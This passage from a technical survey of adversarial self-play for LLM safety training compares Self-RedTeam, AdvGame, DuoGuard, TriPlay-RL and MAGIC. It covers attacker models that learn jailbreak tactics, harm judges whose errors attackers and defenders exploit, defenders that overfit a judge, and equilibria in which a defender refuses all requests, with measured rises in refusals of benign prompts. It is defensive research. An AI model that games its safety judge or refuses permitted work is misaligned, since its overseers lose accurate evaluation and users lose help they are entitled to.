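Four other safety judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't help, because the scores barely separated the two groups. On replies from one Llama model, a judge called JailJudge ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one 64% of the time for a standard attack, but 48% of the time for a version of that attack that used a judge's score to improve its prompts.

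The judge's errors can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported attack success rate (ASR) used up to 10,000 attempts per request. That attack had the lowest ASR after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful.

The sample is deliberately difficult, since one judge had already rated every reply in it harmful. The same judges agree with people much more often on ordinary test sets. The audit also can't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed. But a reinforcement-learning attacker trains on just this kind of reply, because it is rewarded when its judge rates a reply harmful.

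General-purpose language-model judges have the same weakness as safety judges. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that crafted text could manipulate them, though less often when they compared two answers than when they scored one.

### A judge and a discriminator compared

A GAN discriminator makes mistakes too, but they have different consequences.

| | Learned discriminator | Fixed harm judge |
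|---|---|---|
| What the score estimates | How common an output is in the real data, relative to the generator's output | Whether one exchange is harmful |
| Source of labels | The program knows which samples are real | People or other models, before training |
| An error that the other player exploits | Later updates can correct it | It lasts for the whole run |
| Does the standard drift? | Yes, as the generator changes | No, but the outputs can drift away from those the judge trained on |
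| Who can exploit it | The generator, until the discriminator catches up | The attacker, through false alarms, and a learning defender, through missed harm |

Because the judge is fixed, an attack success rate (ASR) from early in training can be compared with one from the end, at least while the judge remains accurate on attacks from both stages. This isn't true of a GAN discriminator's scores, because the discriminator changes during training.

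If the defender is also learning, missed harm is likely to last longer than false alarms. A false alarm rewards the attacker and penalizes the defender, which pushes the defender to stop writing the harmless replies that trigger it. The attacker then loses that source of reward, although the defender's replies may become stranger or less useful. When the judge misses harm, the defender receives no penalty that would push it to change. The attacker receives no reward either, so it shifts to other attacks and the harmful behaviour stays in place.

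A defender can do well without exploiting an error in the judge. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a refusal always scores zero, refusing everything can be part of a Nash equilibrium.

Updating the judge to fix this problem would require labels for the new exchanges. A GAN discriminator gets its labels automatically, because every sample from the generator is labelled as generated. If a harm judge were trained to treat every reply to the attacker as harmful, it would learn to recognise the attacker's style instead of harm. A harm judge also lacks the reference answers used in distillation, so its labels must come from some other source outside the attacker-defender game.

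### DuoGuard: labels inherited from the original text

When the defender is a classifier, the labels can come from existing data. Deng and colleagues trained DuoGuard, a small safety filter, against a text-rewriting generator, starting from about 2 million labelled texts. The generator rewrites each text eight times, often in another language, and each rewrite keeps the original's label of safe or unsafe.

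Deng and colleagues retrain the filter from scratch in each round, on the original texts and every rewrite that an earlier version misclassified. This makes the filter less prone to forgetting old attacks than a discriminator trained only on recent output.

DuoGuard averaged 74.9 across six English tests on F1, a measure that falls with both missed harm and false alarms. LlamaGuard 3, a filter with 16 times as many parameters, averaged 63.4. The two filters had different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial game.

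A comparison with the filter trained only on the original texts is more informative. The first round brought large gains in Spanish and German, which each made up about 5% of the original data but 24% and 35% of the new data, respectively. The generator wrote the new data before it had trained against the filter, so much of the improvement may have come from adding difficult examples in languages that were scarce in the original data, which doesn't require an opponent that learns.

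The inherited labels can also be wrong. If a rewrite makes an unsafe text harmless, the filter may correctly classify it as safe, but the algorithm counts this as a mistake because the text keeps its unsafe label. The generator then learns to produce more such rewrites, and the filter trains on the wrong label. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues give the generator separate instructions for safe and unsafe texts and screen the new data.

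### TriPlay-RL: labels from a vote

In TriPlay-RL, the defender is a chatbot, so the label for an exchange can't be taken from the original prompt. The defender may respond to a harmful request with a dangerous answer, a refusal or safe advice. The judge is trained to distinguish these replies, which earn the defender rewards of −1, 0 and 1 respectively. Because safe advice earns more than a refusal, the defender has a reason to do more than refuse.

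Tan and colleagues train the judge on the attacks and replies from the game. The labels come from majority votes in two groups of other models, one for whether a reply is safe and one for whether it is useful.

They tested the judge on 3,000 replies to prompts from public safety benchmarks.

| Size of judge | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2 | 56.2 |
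| 8 billion | 54.9 | 64.3 |
| 14 billion | 97.0 | 98.2 |

The two smaller judges improved but still misclassified more than a third of the replies. The largest was already nearly perfect on this test. The test set kept only replies that two automatic labelling methods agreed on, so it probably left out many of the hardest cases. All the replies came from Qwen3-8B answering benchmark prompts, not from the final attacker and defender, so the test doesn't measure how well the judge resists exploitation.

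The defender improved on tests outside the training loop. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with little change in reasoning scores. But Tan and colleagues did not train a defender with only the judge frozen, so it is unknown how much the judge contributed to this improvement.

The vote protects the judge only if the voting models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety judges often fail together. One judge was right on 54% of all replies in the balanced set, but on only 17% of those that the other three had misjudged. For some kinds of reply, the judges agreed almost unanimously on verdicts that human labellers rejected. If the attacker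 or defender finds a mistake that the voting models share, updating the judge on the models' votes will reinforce it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a closed loop can amplify evaluation errors and call for outside validation in high-stakes uses.

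## Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues train one language model both to write attacks and to answer them, with separate instructions for each role. The roles share the same weights, so the method takes no more memory than ordinary safety training, but every update for one role also changes the other.

### The rules of the game

Training draws on 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half benign. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. Before each move the model writes out its reasoning, which the opposing role can't see. The judge is WildGuard, a fixed classifier with 7 billion parameters. It decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. These labels set the defender's reward, with $a$ as the stake for harm and $b$ as the stake for refusing at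 the right time:

| Prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $a+b$ | $a-b$ | $-a-b$ |
| Benign | $a-b$ | $a+b$ | $-a+b$ |

The attacker gets the negative of this reward. It also earns a bonus if its rewrite matches the seed in being harmful or benign. Both roles earn a bonus for following the required format.

The algorithm rescales rewards separately for each role, which Liu and colleagues found critical. Suppose the defender wins 90% of exchanges, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If the two roles shared one average, it would be 0, and a failed attack would count as heavily (−1) as a successful one (+1). The rare successful attack instead counts +3, and a failed one only −0.33, when rewards are rescaled using the attacker's own average of −0.8 and standard deviation of 0.6.

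### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. The theorem uses a simpler game than the one in the table. In the simpler game, an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a refusal scores exactly 0.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender would score −1, so the defender's equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing every prompt, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which is impossible at equilibrium.

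The argument also works for the rewards in the table if $a$ is larger than $b$, because a refusal then always scores above zero and a harmful answer always scores below zero. It assumes that the model gives one fixed response to each prompt. If the model samples its responses, the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is not negative, so the model could still give an occasional harmful answer among good ones.

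"Safe" here means safe according to the judge, and the guarantee covers only attacks that the rules allow. More importantly, the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. In the game $xy$, for example, simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the equilibrium.

### What happened in training

In self-play, the defender started weak and improved steadily until the judge rated nearly all its responses harmless, while attack success declined. Liu and colleagues don't report cycling, but their curves average three runs, which can hide cycles that happen at different times in different runs. Training also stopped after 200 steps, with a falling learning rate.

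The clearest difference was in the variety of attacks. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 late attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender wrapped the request in a detailed story in 86.3% of its attacks. Attackers usually collapse onto one tactic like this when the defender is fixed. In self-play, the most common tactic made up 29.8% of attacks. The effective number of tactics is $2^H$, where $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ and $p_i$ is the share of tactic $i$, so two equally common tactics count as 2. This number was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 in self-play.

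This is what one would expect if the defender acts as the discriminator and keeps up with the attacker. Both roles here learn at the same rate, whereas in Tava's setup, where attacks did become less varied, the defender learned far more slowly than the attacker. But training against a defender that also learns wasn't enough to keep attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks, below even those of the attacker trained alone. In a Llama model with its safety training removed, self-play raised the diversity of attacks only about 4% above the untrained model's, so it seems mostly to preserve variety that was already there.

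The table shows the defender's results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. "Chat data" means that training also included ordinary conversations, to protect the model's general abilities. The last column is a win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed (%) | HarmBench attacks that succeed (%) | Suspicious-looking benign requests answered (%) | Chat quality |
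|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play, no reasoning | 30.8 | 3.1 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| Defender only, chat data | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, chat data | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play beats defender-only training on both sets of attacks. Its advantage is less consistent elsewhere. With chat data, it is slightly behind on HarmBench for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and for Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline is also weak because, going by the paper's description of its data, the defender-only model trained on the plain requests and saw no rewritten ones. A fairer test of co-training would give the defender-only model a fixed set of rewritten attacks. This would show how much of the benefit comes from having an opponent that learns, and how much comes from seeing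 disguised requests at all.

Self-play without reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet its defender is one of the most robust in this table. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the model trained this way answered only 52.8% of benign requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.4% before training.

Liu and colleagues checked in several ways whether the defender had merely learned to score well with WildGuard. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did better than the WildGuard-trained model on 8 of 11 safety measures. They also ran three automated attack methods and scored the results with other judges. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of PAIR, which refines a prompt over several attempts, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

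These checks make it unlikely that the gains come from one judge's quirks, although different safety judges can make the same mistakes. The size of the gains is less certain. When La Malfa and colleagues evaluated Self-RedTeam at 14 billion parameters, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 84.5% to 66.1%, a much smaller drop than in the table.

### A defender that always refuses

La Malfa and colleagues' first objection is that the theorem's equilibria include a useless defender that refuses every prompt. If the attacker sends only prompts to which no safe response can score above zero, refusing is a best response. Every attack scores zero against a defender that always refuses, so the attacker can't gain by changing either. An ideal defender refuses malicious prompts and helps with everything else, but the attacker's best strategy against it is also to send only malicious prompts.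 The score is again zero, so it can't be used to distinguish the two defenders.

The objection is correct for the theorem's game, but it mostly does not apply to the game Liu and colleagues trained on. Under the rewards in the first table, if the defender always refuses, the attacker does best by sending benign prompts. The defender would then gain $2b$ per prompt by answering them, so always refusing is not an equilibrium. The Llama result shows that training can still move a long way toward always refusing.

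It applies with full force to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, another design with one model in both roles. Their training uses 5,000 harmful goals and no benign ones. A judge scores each response from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and the rewards are

$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{score}-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5-\text{score}}{4} = 1 - r_{\text{att}}$$

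A defender that refuses everything gets the maximum reward every time. The method also stores both roles' failures and replays them, favouring the hardest and least-practised ones. Replay should reduce forgetting, but it gives the defender no incentive to answer harmless questions.

### Do the two gradients collide?

La Malfa and colleagues' second objection is that shared weights make the roles interfere. Let $V(\theta)$ be the defender's expected reward when the weights $\theta$ play both roles. They define the defender's objective as $J_D = V$ and the attacker's as $J_A = -V$, then examine the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, they argue, improving the defender also improves the attacker. But under these definitions

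$$\nabla J_A = -\nabla J_D, \qquad \langle\nabla J_A,\nabla J_D\rangle = -\|\nabla J_D\|^2$$

so the gradients never point the same way. The inner product only restates that the game is zero-sum. Adding the two gradients gives exactly zero, so a model that followed both would never learn anything. The combined objective in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* has the same problem if it weights the roles equally, since the two rewards then add up to 1 in every conversation.

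In practice each role differentiates only the probability of its own output. For an attack $p$, a response $s$ and a defender's reward $R$, the updates are

$$g_D = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(s\mid p)\big], \qquad g_A = -\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(p)\big]$$

These are not negatives of each other, and La Malfa and colleagues' formula for the combined update does take this form. The full gradient of $V$ is $g_D - g_A$, so a small defender step of size $\eta$ changes the defender's score by

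$$\eta\left(\|g_D\|^2 - \langle g_A, g_D\rangle\right)$$

The second term disappears with separate weights, but with shared weights it measures the interference between the two roles. If $\langle g_A, g_D\rangle$ is positive, the defender's step also strengthens the attacks, which reduces the defender's gain. If it is negative, the step weakens the attacks, and the defender's score rises partly because its opponent has got worse. The negative case is the one to worry about, but the sign has to be measured because the algebra doesn't determine it.

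La Malfa and colleagues also point out that when the defender resists an attack, the update makes that attack less likely. This alone doesn't indicate a problem, since an attacker with its own weights would also become less likely to repeat a failed attack.

Liu and colleagues found what looks like interference between the two roles. Their Llama 3.1 8B attacker refused to write 25.3% of its attacks, while the Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11%. They attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse, which carries over into the attacker's role through the shared weights. They don't report a refusal rate for Llama before this training, so it isn't clear how much the defender's training added.

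### What GAN theory says about shared weights

GAN theory has little to say directly, because a generator and discriminator normally have separate weights and the convergence proofs rely on it. The game $xy$ can at least be adapted. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are no longer free numbers but two readings of the same weights, $x = u\cdot\theta$ and $y = w\cdot\theta$, where $u$ and $w$ are directions of length 1. Their overlap is $c = u\cdot w$. If each player follows the gradient of its own reading, then with very small steps

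$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y + cx, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - cy$$

The eigenvalues are $\pm i\sqrt{1-c^2}$. With no overlap, the players move in circles, as in the original game. With an overlap of 0.9, they move around an ellipse without settling, and each lap takes 2.3 times as long. With complete overlap, the two pulls cancel and the players stay wherever they start.

In this game, sharing slows the cycle without damping it, and a model that shared everything would look stable only because it had stopped learning. That outcome is close to the "stagnant middle ground" La Malfa and colleagues describe, but here it requires complete overlap between the roles. A language model with different instructions for each role presumably falls between no overlap and complete overlap. Cai and colleagues' RARO also uses one model in two opposing roles, and without its replay buffer, the policy rotated through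 old tricks. This suggests that sharing doesn't prevent cycling in practice either.

### Separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues address this by freezing the original model and giving each role its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen ones. The adapters add about 1% to 3% to the model's size, so most of the memory savings remain.

The attackers improved. La Malfa and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, had each attacker rewrite them, and used GPT-5.4 to judge the results.

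| Attacker and target | 3 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-weights attacker, untrained model | 18 | 9 |
| Separate-adapter attacker, untrained model | 35 | 24 |
| Shared-weights attacker, separate-adapter defender | 6 | 6 |
| Separate-adapter attacker, shared-weights defender | 17 | 18 |

With 100 attempts each, the 17-point gap in the first column has a margin of error of about 12 points, so its direction is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. The last two rows reflect both the strength of the attacker and the weakness of the defender. The cause of the gap is also uncertain. At 3 billion parameters, the shared-weights attacker often failed to do the task at all, writing advice on improving the prompt instead of an attack. The new method also makes two changes, separating the roles and freezing the original model. Training one shared adapter for both roles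 would have distinguished the effects of these two changes.

For defenders, the benefit shrinks with size. At 3 billion parameters, HarmBench attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time with separate adapters and 15.6% with shared weights. At 7 billion both scored 15.6%. The results at 14 billion are mixed:

| 14-billion model | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 |
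| Shared weights | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| Separate adapters | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 |

DAN is a collection of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. The shared model did better on two of these three tests, which suggests that conflicting gradients were not crippling shared-weights training. Training with separate adapters could also be unstable. One 7-billion-parameter run collapsed between steps 50 and 100, and the model then complied with only 3.2% of the benign requests in one test. Collapsed runs typically produced strings of exclamation marks.

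In October 2026, several of the same researchers and two of the Self-RedTeam researchers extended the method to conversations. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies mosaic attacks, which split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. The researchers trained separate adapters on three other models. On held-out requests, the trained attacker raised the success rate against the untrained Qwen3.6 model from 17% to 29%, and the trained defender lowered the untrained attacker's rate from 17% to 7.7%. For Gemma 4, the trained attacker raised the rate from 63% to 74.3%, and the trained defender lowered it to 48.5%.

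Some of the defenders' gain came from refusing more. On benign WildJailbreak requests, refusals rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma. *Reflections and Fragments* also proves that always refusing remains an equilibrium over several turns when the game scores only safety. It proposes maximising helpfulness among defenders that never fail.

Giving each role its own weights removes the interference term, but the attacker's prompts still shape the defender's training. The paper states that this separation does not by itself imply convergence to an equilibrium.

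## AdvGame and AdvGRPO: separate attacker and defender models

La Malfa and colleagues gave each role its own adapter on top of a shared frozen model. AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues released in December 2025, trains two complete models because, they argue, a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already an unsafe defender. AdvGame also changes the attacker's reward, the judge's scoring method, and which copies of the models generate the training samples.

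### One step of AdvGame

Each step starts from a seed request, harmful or benign, which the defender never sees. The attacker rewrites the seed into two prompts, and a prompt that no longer makes the same request loses automatically. The defender writes two responses to each remaining prompt, and the judge picks the better one. If the seed is benign, the judge prefers the response that complies more fully. For a harmful seed, it prefers the one that better deflects, by engaging with the subject without fulfilling the seed request. The judge is instructed to give a flat refusal only 3 to 5 points out of 10, so a defender that refuses harmful requests can still improve.

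The judge then compares the attacker's two prompts using the defender's better response to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly stronger defender than the current one. Paulus and colleagues took this idea from optimistic updates, and it helped slightly.

Both models train on the winning and losing samples with the DPO loss, in the same step. The samples come from copies of the two models whose weights are exponential moving averages (EMAs) of the trained weights, unlike in GANs, where the EMA doesn't affect training. Paulus and colleagues also keep these averaged copies as the final models.

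The paper is unclear about how far these copies lag behind the current models. Its formula gives the newest weights a share of 0.95, which would make each copy almost identical to the current model. But the text calls 0.95 a decay rate, which normally means the share that the old copy keeps. Each copy would then average the weights over roughly the last 20 steps. This second reading seems more likely, because the copies make a large difference in the experiments.

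### Why the attacker's reward is not the defender's negated

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's reward for the outcome is the negative of the defender's. Suppose the judge gives each response one score for deflection and another for compliance. The table shows made-up scores for three responses to a harmful seed, using the deflection score as the defender's reward.

| Response | Deflection (defender's reward) | Compliance | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
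|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe redirection | 9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the negated reward, the attacker earns as much for provoking gibberish as for provoking a harmful answer, and gibberish is probably easier to provoke. AdvGame instead swaps the two standards, so the attacker earns the compliance score on harmful seeds and the deflection score on benign ones. The attacker therefore gains when the defender mistakes one kind of request for the other. Neither player gains from gibberish, and the game is no longer zero-sum, as in a GAN with the non-saturating loss.

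Paulus and colleagues did not train a version with the negated reward, so this argument has not been tested directly. How much it matters depends on the judge. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains separate attacker and defender models with a negated reward, and its defender still becomes much more robust. Its judge labels a response as safe or unsafe and as a refusal or not. If the judge labels gibberish as safe, the attacker still earns far more from a harmful answer.

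### Which parts of AdvGame matter

Paulus and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured the attack success rate (ASR) against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender. GRPO, in the last row, is a policy gradient method that scores each sample relative to others for the same prompt, as in Tava's runs.

| Training | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
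| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Pointwise judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No EMA copies | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

The "fixed" attacker learned only to produce its output in the right format. This is close to the comparison missing from Self-RedTeam, because the defender sees disguised requests but its opponent doesn't learn to beat it. On HarmBench, nearly all of the improvement remains. On WildJailbreak, training against the fixed attacker leaves twice as many successful attacks as the full method, but still gives 53 of the 61 points of improvement. Most of the benefit therefore comes from seeing rewritten requests, and a learning opponent adds less. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so the difference on HarmBench could be due to chance.

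A pointwise judge scores each response alone, and the training program then compares the scores. Rewards during training looked better with this judge than with the pairwise one, but the resulting defender was much weaker. Rewards also looked better when Paulus and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. In both cases the models had probably found answers that the judge overrated.

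Removing the EMA copies hurt results the most, but the copies helped only with preference losses. When Paulus and colleagues used them to generate samples for GRPO, ASR rose from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. DPO can learn from a comparison between any two responses, regardless of which model generated them. A policy gradient estimates how the current model's average reward changes, so samples from an older model can bias the estimate.

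The full method reduced the share of WildJailbreak's benign prompts that the defender answered, from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. DAN attacks still succeeded against the Llama defender 42% of the time, down from 49.3%. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's weaker results to its attacker, which was worse at writing benign prompts that look suspicious and so gave the defender less practice with them.

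### What a KL penalty does to a game

Both AdvGame players pay a KL penalty for moving away from their starting models. The quadratic costs that damped the game $xy$ show what such a penalty buys and what it costs, once they pull toward an anchor point $(x_0, y_0)$ that need not be the equilibrium:

$$\min_x \max_y\ \ xy + \frac{c}{2}(x-x_0)^2 - \frac{c}{2}(y-y_0)^2$$

Suppose first that the anchor is at the equilibrium, so $x_0=y_0=0$. A simultaneous step of size $h$ gives

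$$x_{t+1} = (1-hc)\,x_t - h y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = (1-hc)\,y_t + h x_t$$

and multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-hc)^2+h^2$. This is below 1 exactly when

$$h < \frac{2c}{1+c^2}$$

A weak penalty therefore allows only small steps. Convergence is fastest at half the limit.

If the anchor is not at the true equilibrium, the players settle at a compromise. Setting both slopes to zero shows that their resting point's distance from the equilibrium is $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ times the anchor's distance from it. The table uses an anchor one unit from the equilibrium.

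| Penalty $c$ | Largest step that converges | Share of distance to the resting point left after 100 steps, at the best step size | Resting point's distance from the true equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 61% | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.3% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.00 | almost none | 0.71 |

A strong penalty makes training fast and stable but stops it well short of the original game's equilibrium. In language-model training, the anchor is the starting model, which is presumably far from any equilibrium, since it still needs training.

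Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for a method they call magnetic mirror descent. At each step, a player with policy $\pi_t$ and action values $q_t$ moves to

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q_t(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

The fixed policy $\rho$ is the magnet, $\alpha$ is the strength of its pull, and $\eta$ is the step size. The last iterate converges exponentially fast if $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ measures how sharply the players' gradients change as the players move. On $xy$, $L$ is 1 and $\alpha$ corresponds to $c$, so the theorem guarantees convergence for step sizes up to $c$. When the penalty is weak, this is about half the exact limit.

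With a magnet that gives every action equal probability, the players reach a quantal response equilibrium, in which each favours better actions without always choosing the best one. *NashDreamer* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, points out that an opponent playing a best response can always gain something against such a policy, however long training runs.

Moving the anchor avoids the compromise. On $xy$ with $c=1$, the players first settle 0.71 units from the equilibrium. If the anchor then moves to that point, they settle 0.50 units away, and after ten such moves they are 0.03 units away. Each move is exactly an implicit step of size $1/c$, and repeated implicit steps converge on $xy$ at any step size. Sokota and colleagues tried a magnet that trails behind the current policy, and the policy approached a Nash equilibrium in small card and board games. *NashDreamer* reports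 no known proof that magnetic mirror descent converges when the magnet moves.

### From preference games to AdvGame's averaged copies

AdvGame's use of EMA copies comes from work on a different game. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, have two policies answer the same prompt, and the reward is the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. With KL penalties, this game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy:

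$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{a}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-a}$$

If the current policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference gives each 0.5, and $a=0.5$, the mixture gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Munos and colleagues proved that the last policy converges when training can set the probability of every answer separately. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves last-iterate convergence for a related method, with an error at most proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ steps.

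Network weights don't allow such separate control. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies the same preference game with policies that depend on shared weights. Its convergence proof for plain self-play requires the KL penalty to be strong enough relative to how much a change in the weights changes the policy. Adding a second anchor that follows the policy removes this requirement. The practical version of the method uses an EMA as the moving anchor.

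AdvGame's EMA copies generate the samples but don't pull the current weights back. On $xy$, if each player steps against an EMA of the opponent's number with $\beta=0.95$ and $h=0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium soon grows by 2.9% per step, compared with 0.5% for ordinary simultaneous steps. An optimistic update anticipates the opponent's next position, but an EMA supplies an old one, so the players turn even later than with ordinary steps. If each player's number is instead pulled toward an EMA of itself, small steps spiral inward and the equilibrium stays where it was.

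So the large benefit of averaging in AdvGame probably doesn't come from damping the kind of rotation found in $xy$. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own newest samples overfits to recent changes, which averaging would smooth out. Keeping the averaged copies as the final models may also help, as it does in GANs. The copies don't closely approximate the mixture in Nash-MD, because with a memory of 20 steps, the starting model's share of the EMA falls to 0.6% after 100 steps, and AdvGame trains for up to 1,000.

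### Does AdvGame have a unique equilibrium?

Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. In their account, the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt and doesn't depend on the attacker. A reward with a KL penalty has a single best policy, so the defender has one optimal strategy, and the attacker has a single best reply to it.

This works if the defender knows the seed. But the defender sees only the prompt $x$, while its reward depends on the seed $s$ and on whether that seed was harmful, $c$. Its best response has to average over the seeds that could have led to the prompt:

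$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{def}}(c,s,x,y)\,\big|\,x\big]\right)$$

That average depends on the attacker. Suppose harmful and benign seeds are equally common, and the attacker turns 8% of harmful seeds and 2% of benign ones into the same ambiguous question about locks. The seed behind that question is then harmful with probability 0.8. Suppose also that the defender earns 1 for choosing correctly between answering and deflecting and 0 otherwise, and starts with no preference between the two. At $\beta=0.1$, its best response is to deflect 99.8% of the time. If the attacker reverses the two percentages, the defender's best response is to deflect 0.2% of the time.

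The paper's appendix notes that the defender must infer the seed's type from the prompt, but the uniqueness argument relies on the defender already knowing it. The argument would still hold if every prompt revealed its seed's type. The rule that prompts must stay faithful to their seeds makes this more likely, but the attacker is rewarded when the defender confuses the two types, which encourages prompts that hide the type.

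There can even be several equilibria. Suppose two harmful seeds concern different subjects, and the attacker can phrase either one as either of two vague prompts. A response on the right subject scores 0.6 for the defender and 0.3 for the attacker, and a response on the wrong subject scores 0 for both. Both players benefit from a code in which each prompt stands for a different subject, and the reverse code works equally well. With $\beta=0.1$, each code is an equilibrium in which the attacker follows it for about 95% of seeds, and there is a third equilibrium in which the prompts carry no information about the subject. This example is contrived, but it satisfies every assumption of the uniqueness argument except that the defender knows the seed.

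### When the defender moves second

In *MAGIC* (February 2026), the defender sees the attacker's prompt before answering, so Wen and colleagues use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. It requires the defender to give a best response to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

They prove that if some safe fallback, such as a refusal, always scores at least zero, then every answer the defender can give at this equilibrium scores at least zero. The defender gives only the highest-scoring answers to each prompt, and because the fallback is available, the highest score can't be negative. When the defender samples its answers, Self-RedTeam's argument guarantees only that their average score is at least zero.

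Subgame perfection, the stricter solution, also answers La Malfa and colleagues' objection about a defender that always refuses. It rules out such a defender if a helpful answer would score higher on even one possible prompt, whether or not the attacker sends that prompt. Training enforces this only for prompts the defender receives, so Wen and colleagues still need benign seeds, which make up half of their data.

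The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the prompt and the response. In the training algorithm, as in AdvGame, the reward also depends on whether the hidden seed was harmful. The safety guarantee can still hold, as in Self-RedTeam, if the stake for harm is larger than the stake for refusing correctly. But whether the defender should help with an ambiguous prompt again depends on how the attacker tends to behave. The standard solution for such games is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally given its beliefs about the seed, and those beliefs match what the attacker does.

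Wen and colleagues first taught the attacker 20 rewriting strategies by maximum likelihood, then alternated between GRPO updates for the defender and for the attacker. They also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. These tests can reveal cycling because they show whether an old attack works again on a late defender. They report that the attacker improved early, the defender caught up, and the game settled. However, settled scores alone don't establish an equilibrium.

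Freezing the attacker had a different effect in *MAGIC* than in AdvGame. On WildJailbreak, the ASR was 12.7% for the defender trained against a frozen attacker and 19.8% for the one trained against a learning attacker. The main benefit of the learning attacker was fewer needless refusals. Its defender answered 94.5% of the safe requests in XSTest, which look harmful but aren't, compared with 81.2% for the defender trained against a frozen attacker.

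### AdvGRPO: taking turns after a head start

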